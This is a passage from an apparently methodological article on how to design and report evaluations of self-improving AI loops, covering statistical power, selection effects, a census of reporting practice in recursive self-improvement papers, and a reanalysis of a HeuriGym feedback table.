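| The procedure raises average reward | Cannot test | 0.51 |
| The best or worst score rose | 0.62 (of 8 candidates, one run) | 0.58 (of 4 candidates, across runs) |
| The trend is upward | 0.28 (one run) | 0.50 (across runs) |
| Every round beats the one before | 0.49 at each step (one run) | Cannot test |

Design A is better for describing one run. It can detect a modest rise in the average and trace the path through all eight rounds, but it would need a total rise of about 3.5 points to confirm a rise in every round. It is also better for deciding whether improvement has levelled off. With a margin of 0.1 points a round, it would confirm a true plateau 58 per cent of the time, whereas design B audits only two rounds in the second half of the loop.

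Design A gives no information about the procedure in general, because another run might move in the opposite direction. Design B can test the average gain of the procedure, but only if the gain is large. If the true average gain were 0.25 points, the t-test on six runs would detect it less than a third of the time. A two-sided sign test would reach significance only if all six runs improved.

Estimating how often the procedure works takes many more runs. Under Noori and colleagues' rule, estimating a probability to within a given margin of error takes at most about 1/margin² − 4 runs. Estimating the share of runs that improve therefore takes up to 21 runs for a margin of 20 percentage points, and up to 96 for a margin of 10. With their type of confidence interval, even six improvements in six runs are compatible with a procedure that works only 56 per cent of the time.

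The best and worst scores of the two designs are not comparable. For the same unchanged generator, the highest and lowest observed scores would average 6.64 and 3.36 in design A, and 6.26 and 3.74 in design B. Picking the candidate with the highest human score also brings back the winner's curse, which adds about 0.4 points in both designs. The experimenter can avoid this by having the automatic scorer pick one candidate per prompt and reporting the human ratings of those picks. These ratings are also closer to what a user would get. However, each round of design A then has only 20 picks, and their average has a standard error of up to 0.26 points.

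The better design for detecting rare failures depends on how they arise. If annotators find no failures in the last round, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.9 per cent with design A's 160 candidates and 0.6 per cent with design B's 480, which favours design B. But if some runs teach the model a bad habit that shows in most of its outputs, the number of runs matters more than the number of candidates. After six clean runs, the share of runs that go wrong could still be as high as 39 per cent, and after one clean run it could be as high as 95 per cent.

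Spreading the ratings over more runs would test the procedure's average gain better than either design. Dropping design B's two middle rounds would let the same number of ratings cover 12 runs, lowering the smallest detectable gain from 0.51 to 0.32 points. Also collecting only one rating per candidate would let them cover 24 runs and lower it to 0.22. The extra runs may cost more than the ratings, so the choice depends on the cost of running the loop.

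Design B could also give each run its own 20 prompts, for 120 in total. When all runs share the same prompts, the t-test treats those prompts as fixed, so its interval is too narrow for a claim about new prompts. When each run has different prompts, the gains vary by chance with both the run and the prompts, and the same t-test accounts for both. If the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detectable gain becomes 0.54 points, only slightly more than before.

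### Matching the claim to the design and the report

The next table gives the smallest reasonable design for each claim. The figures are for the running example with one rating per candidate, so other experiments need their own calculation.

| Claim | Minimum design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The final version beats the starting version | 1 run; about 500 new candidates from each version for a rise of 0.25 | Both held-out averages, the difference and its interval |
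| The procedure tends to improve outputs | 6 runs if all of them improve; about 17 for an average gain of 0.25 | The gain in every run, their average and its interval |
| The best reward rose | The same number of candidates and ratings in both rounds; about 60 prompts to match the average's precision with 20 | The number of candidates behind each "best", and new ratings of the winners |
| Fewer than 1% of outputs fail | 299 independent candidates with no failures | Failures, candidates, prompts and the upper limit |
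| The trend is upward | 5 rounds for a rank test on one run; 6 runs for a claim about the procedure | The slope and its interval |
| Every round improves | An audit of every round; about 5,800 candidates per round for steps of 0.1 | Every step with its interval |
| Improvement has levelled off | A margin chosen in advance; about 340 candidates in each of 4 late rounds | The late slope, its 90% interval and the margin |

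Every claim also needs the counts at each level, the selection score next to the held-out score, and the agreement between annotators. With invented results, a report of design B could read:

> We audited six runs at rounds 1, 3, 6 and 8 on 20 held-out prompts, with 4 candidates per prompt and 2 ratings per candidate. Average held-out reward rose by 0.55 points from round 1 to round 8 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.92, t-test on 6 runs). The automatic selection score rose by 1.90 points over the same rounds. Agreement between annotators was 0.50, measured as the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rating.

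Showing the two scores side by side shows how much of the gain carried over. Chen and colleagues, who also calculated the result a loop would show when nothing improves, collected examples from recent papers on self-improving systems. One system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, rewrites its own coding agent. Its accuracy on the 60 tasks used during evolution rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, a gain of 42.4 points, but it gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the winner's curse alone, but a reader who saw only the 42.4-point gain would expect much larger gains on other benchmarks than the system achieved.

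Repeating the evaluation can also reveal selection effects. In another example, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

The report should also list any human repairs to the loop. In one robotics study, people repaired the software about twice for every new skill the loop accepted, so the loop alone did not produce the result.

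### How often papers report this evidence

Chen and colleagues searched for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's improvements help it improve further. In October 2026 they found 173 records and judged 114 of them eligible. Ninety of the eligible papers describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

Of the 90 studies, 54 (60 per cent) evaluated the result on tasks that played no part in selection. Another 27 used evaluation tasks that were only partly separate, or did not explain how the tasks related to the loop. Forty-six studies (51 per cent) reported uncertainty for their headline results, and 20 (22 per cent) examined two or more reruns of the whole loop. The 66 studies (73 per cent) that reported a single run or did not give the number offer little evidence of repeatability.

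Even these figures rest on lenient criteria. Any standard deviation, interval or bootstrap counted as uncertainty, even if it covered only repeated evaluations of a single final product. Two reruns counted as audited reruns, although Chen and colleagues themselves say that two runs do not establish a reliable gain.

Evidence about how quality changed from round to round was also scarce. Of the 45 studies that claimed that gains built up over rounds, 27 audited more than the end point, and only 7 reported selection and audit scores for the same rounds. Without both scores, a reader cannot tell when the selection score began to diverge from real quality.

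The coding contains errors. A language-model assistant proposed the codes, and a human coder then independently coded 30 randomly chosen studies. Agreement was high on several items, including reported uncertainty and audited reruns, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was less consistent on other items, such as whether the evaluation tasks were separate from selection.

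A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the human, and sided with the human in 174 of them. By this standard, 81 per cent of the assistant's codes were right. The third reader's decisions are a useful reference, but one person made them all, so they may contain mistakes.

Of the 22 studies in the human-coded sample, 45 per cent evaluated on tasks unused for selection and 14 per cent audited two or more reruns. In the other 68 studies, where most codes had no human check, the shares were 65 and 25 per cent. The 60 per cent figure for all 90 studies is therefore probably too high, but the human-coded sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for its 45 per cent figure runs from about 27 to 65 per cent.

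The census covers only papers that use one phrase, and more than half of the records date from September 2026 or later. Researchers who work on prompt optimization or program search under other names may follow different practices. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 established works on self-improvement, most of them outside their search, and 25 per cent of those audited two or more reruns. The shortage of repeated runs is therefore probably not limited to the newest papers.

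### Checking one published table

A reviewer often has only a table and a sentence interpreting it. *HeuriGym* had the model Gemini-2.5-Pro write programs for nine optimization problems and revise them after feedback. One of its tables compares 1, 5 and 10 rounds of feedback on 218 evaluation instances. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of instances with a valid solution and the quality of those solutions relative to an expert's. The benchmark calculates this score for each problem, then averages the scores, giving more weight to problems with more instances. The counts below are calculated from the published shares.

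| Feedback rounds | Valid solutions, of 218 | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 0.7290 | 0.6253 |
| 5 | 132 | 0.7313 | 0.6259 |
| 10 | 141 | 0.6700 | 0.6170 |

The paper suggests that a moderate number of rounds can help but too many may overwhelm the model. This interpretation is based on a rise of 0.0006 and a fall of 0.0089.

The first check is whether the paper gives any measure of noise. Neither the main text nor the appendix of additional experiments reports repeated runs or intervals for these scores. The paper says that setting the temperature to 0 removes randomness between runs, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that the results of the coding agents they tested still varied at that setting.

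The scores give a further reason for doubt. In its appendix on temperature, *HeuriGym* says that each problem's score is the highest achieved in any of ten iterations, and the score there for temperature 0 is the same 0.6170. If outputs were fully repeatable, a ten-round run would begin with the same five rounds as a five-round run, so its highest score could not be lower. Yet the score fell between 5 and 10 rounds. Either the runs differed by chance, or the experimenters chose the reported version in some other way, such as by its score on the demonstration instances. In either case, the fall does not show that extra feedback made the model worse.

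The number of independent observations is also much smaller than 218, and for a claim about optimization problems in general, the sample size is nine problems. The model writes one program per problem, so the instances of a problem tend to succeed or fail together. In the main results, Gemini-2.5-Pro solved every instance of three problems and none of two others.

With so few problems, small changes in the scores on one or two of them can change the combined score. If the score on each problem typically changed by 0.1 between repeats, the combined score would change by about 0.034, almost four times the reported fall. The 0.1 is an assumption, because no repeats exist, but changes of this size seem plausible given the scores in the paper. On the pickup and delivery planning problem, the score was 0.2350 after one round, 0.3330 after five and 0.4196 after ten.

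The main text's argument that repeated feedback is valuable is based on pickup and delivery alone, and the table for the whole benchmark is in the appendix. Pickup and delivery accounts for 30 of the 218 instances, so the rise in its score between 1 and 10 rounds should have added about 0.025 to the combined score, which instead fell by 0.008. If both tables describe the same runs, the scores on the other eight problems fell by about 0.04 on average. A reader who saw only the main text would conclude that feedback helped, though the appendix table might suggest that it made no difference.

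There is better evidence that the first few rounds of feedback help. Gemini-2.5-Pro had valid solutions for 20.2 per cent of instances (44) after its first attempt, 64.2 per cent (140) within five attempts and 65.1 per cent within ten. These figures cannot fall, because an instance counts as solved if any attempt so far solved it. But the rise from 44 to 140 is large, and it fits the paper's account of programs that first crashed or broke a constraint and then worked after correction. The row for one feedback round already shows valid solutions for 135 instances, so it probably includes the first correction.

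The three combined scores therefore support only the conclusion that single runs with 1, 5 and 10 rounds of feedback ended with similar results. They are weak evidence against a large overall gain from the later rounds, and they do not establish a decline, a best number of rounds or a plateau.

A better experiment would score versions from the same runs after 1, 5 and 10 rounds on the evaluation instances, choosing each version by a rule fixed in advance. If the change between rounds 5 and 10 had a standard deviation of 0.034 between runs, detecting an average change of 0.01 would take about 90 runs, and detecting one of 0.05 would take about six.
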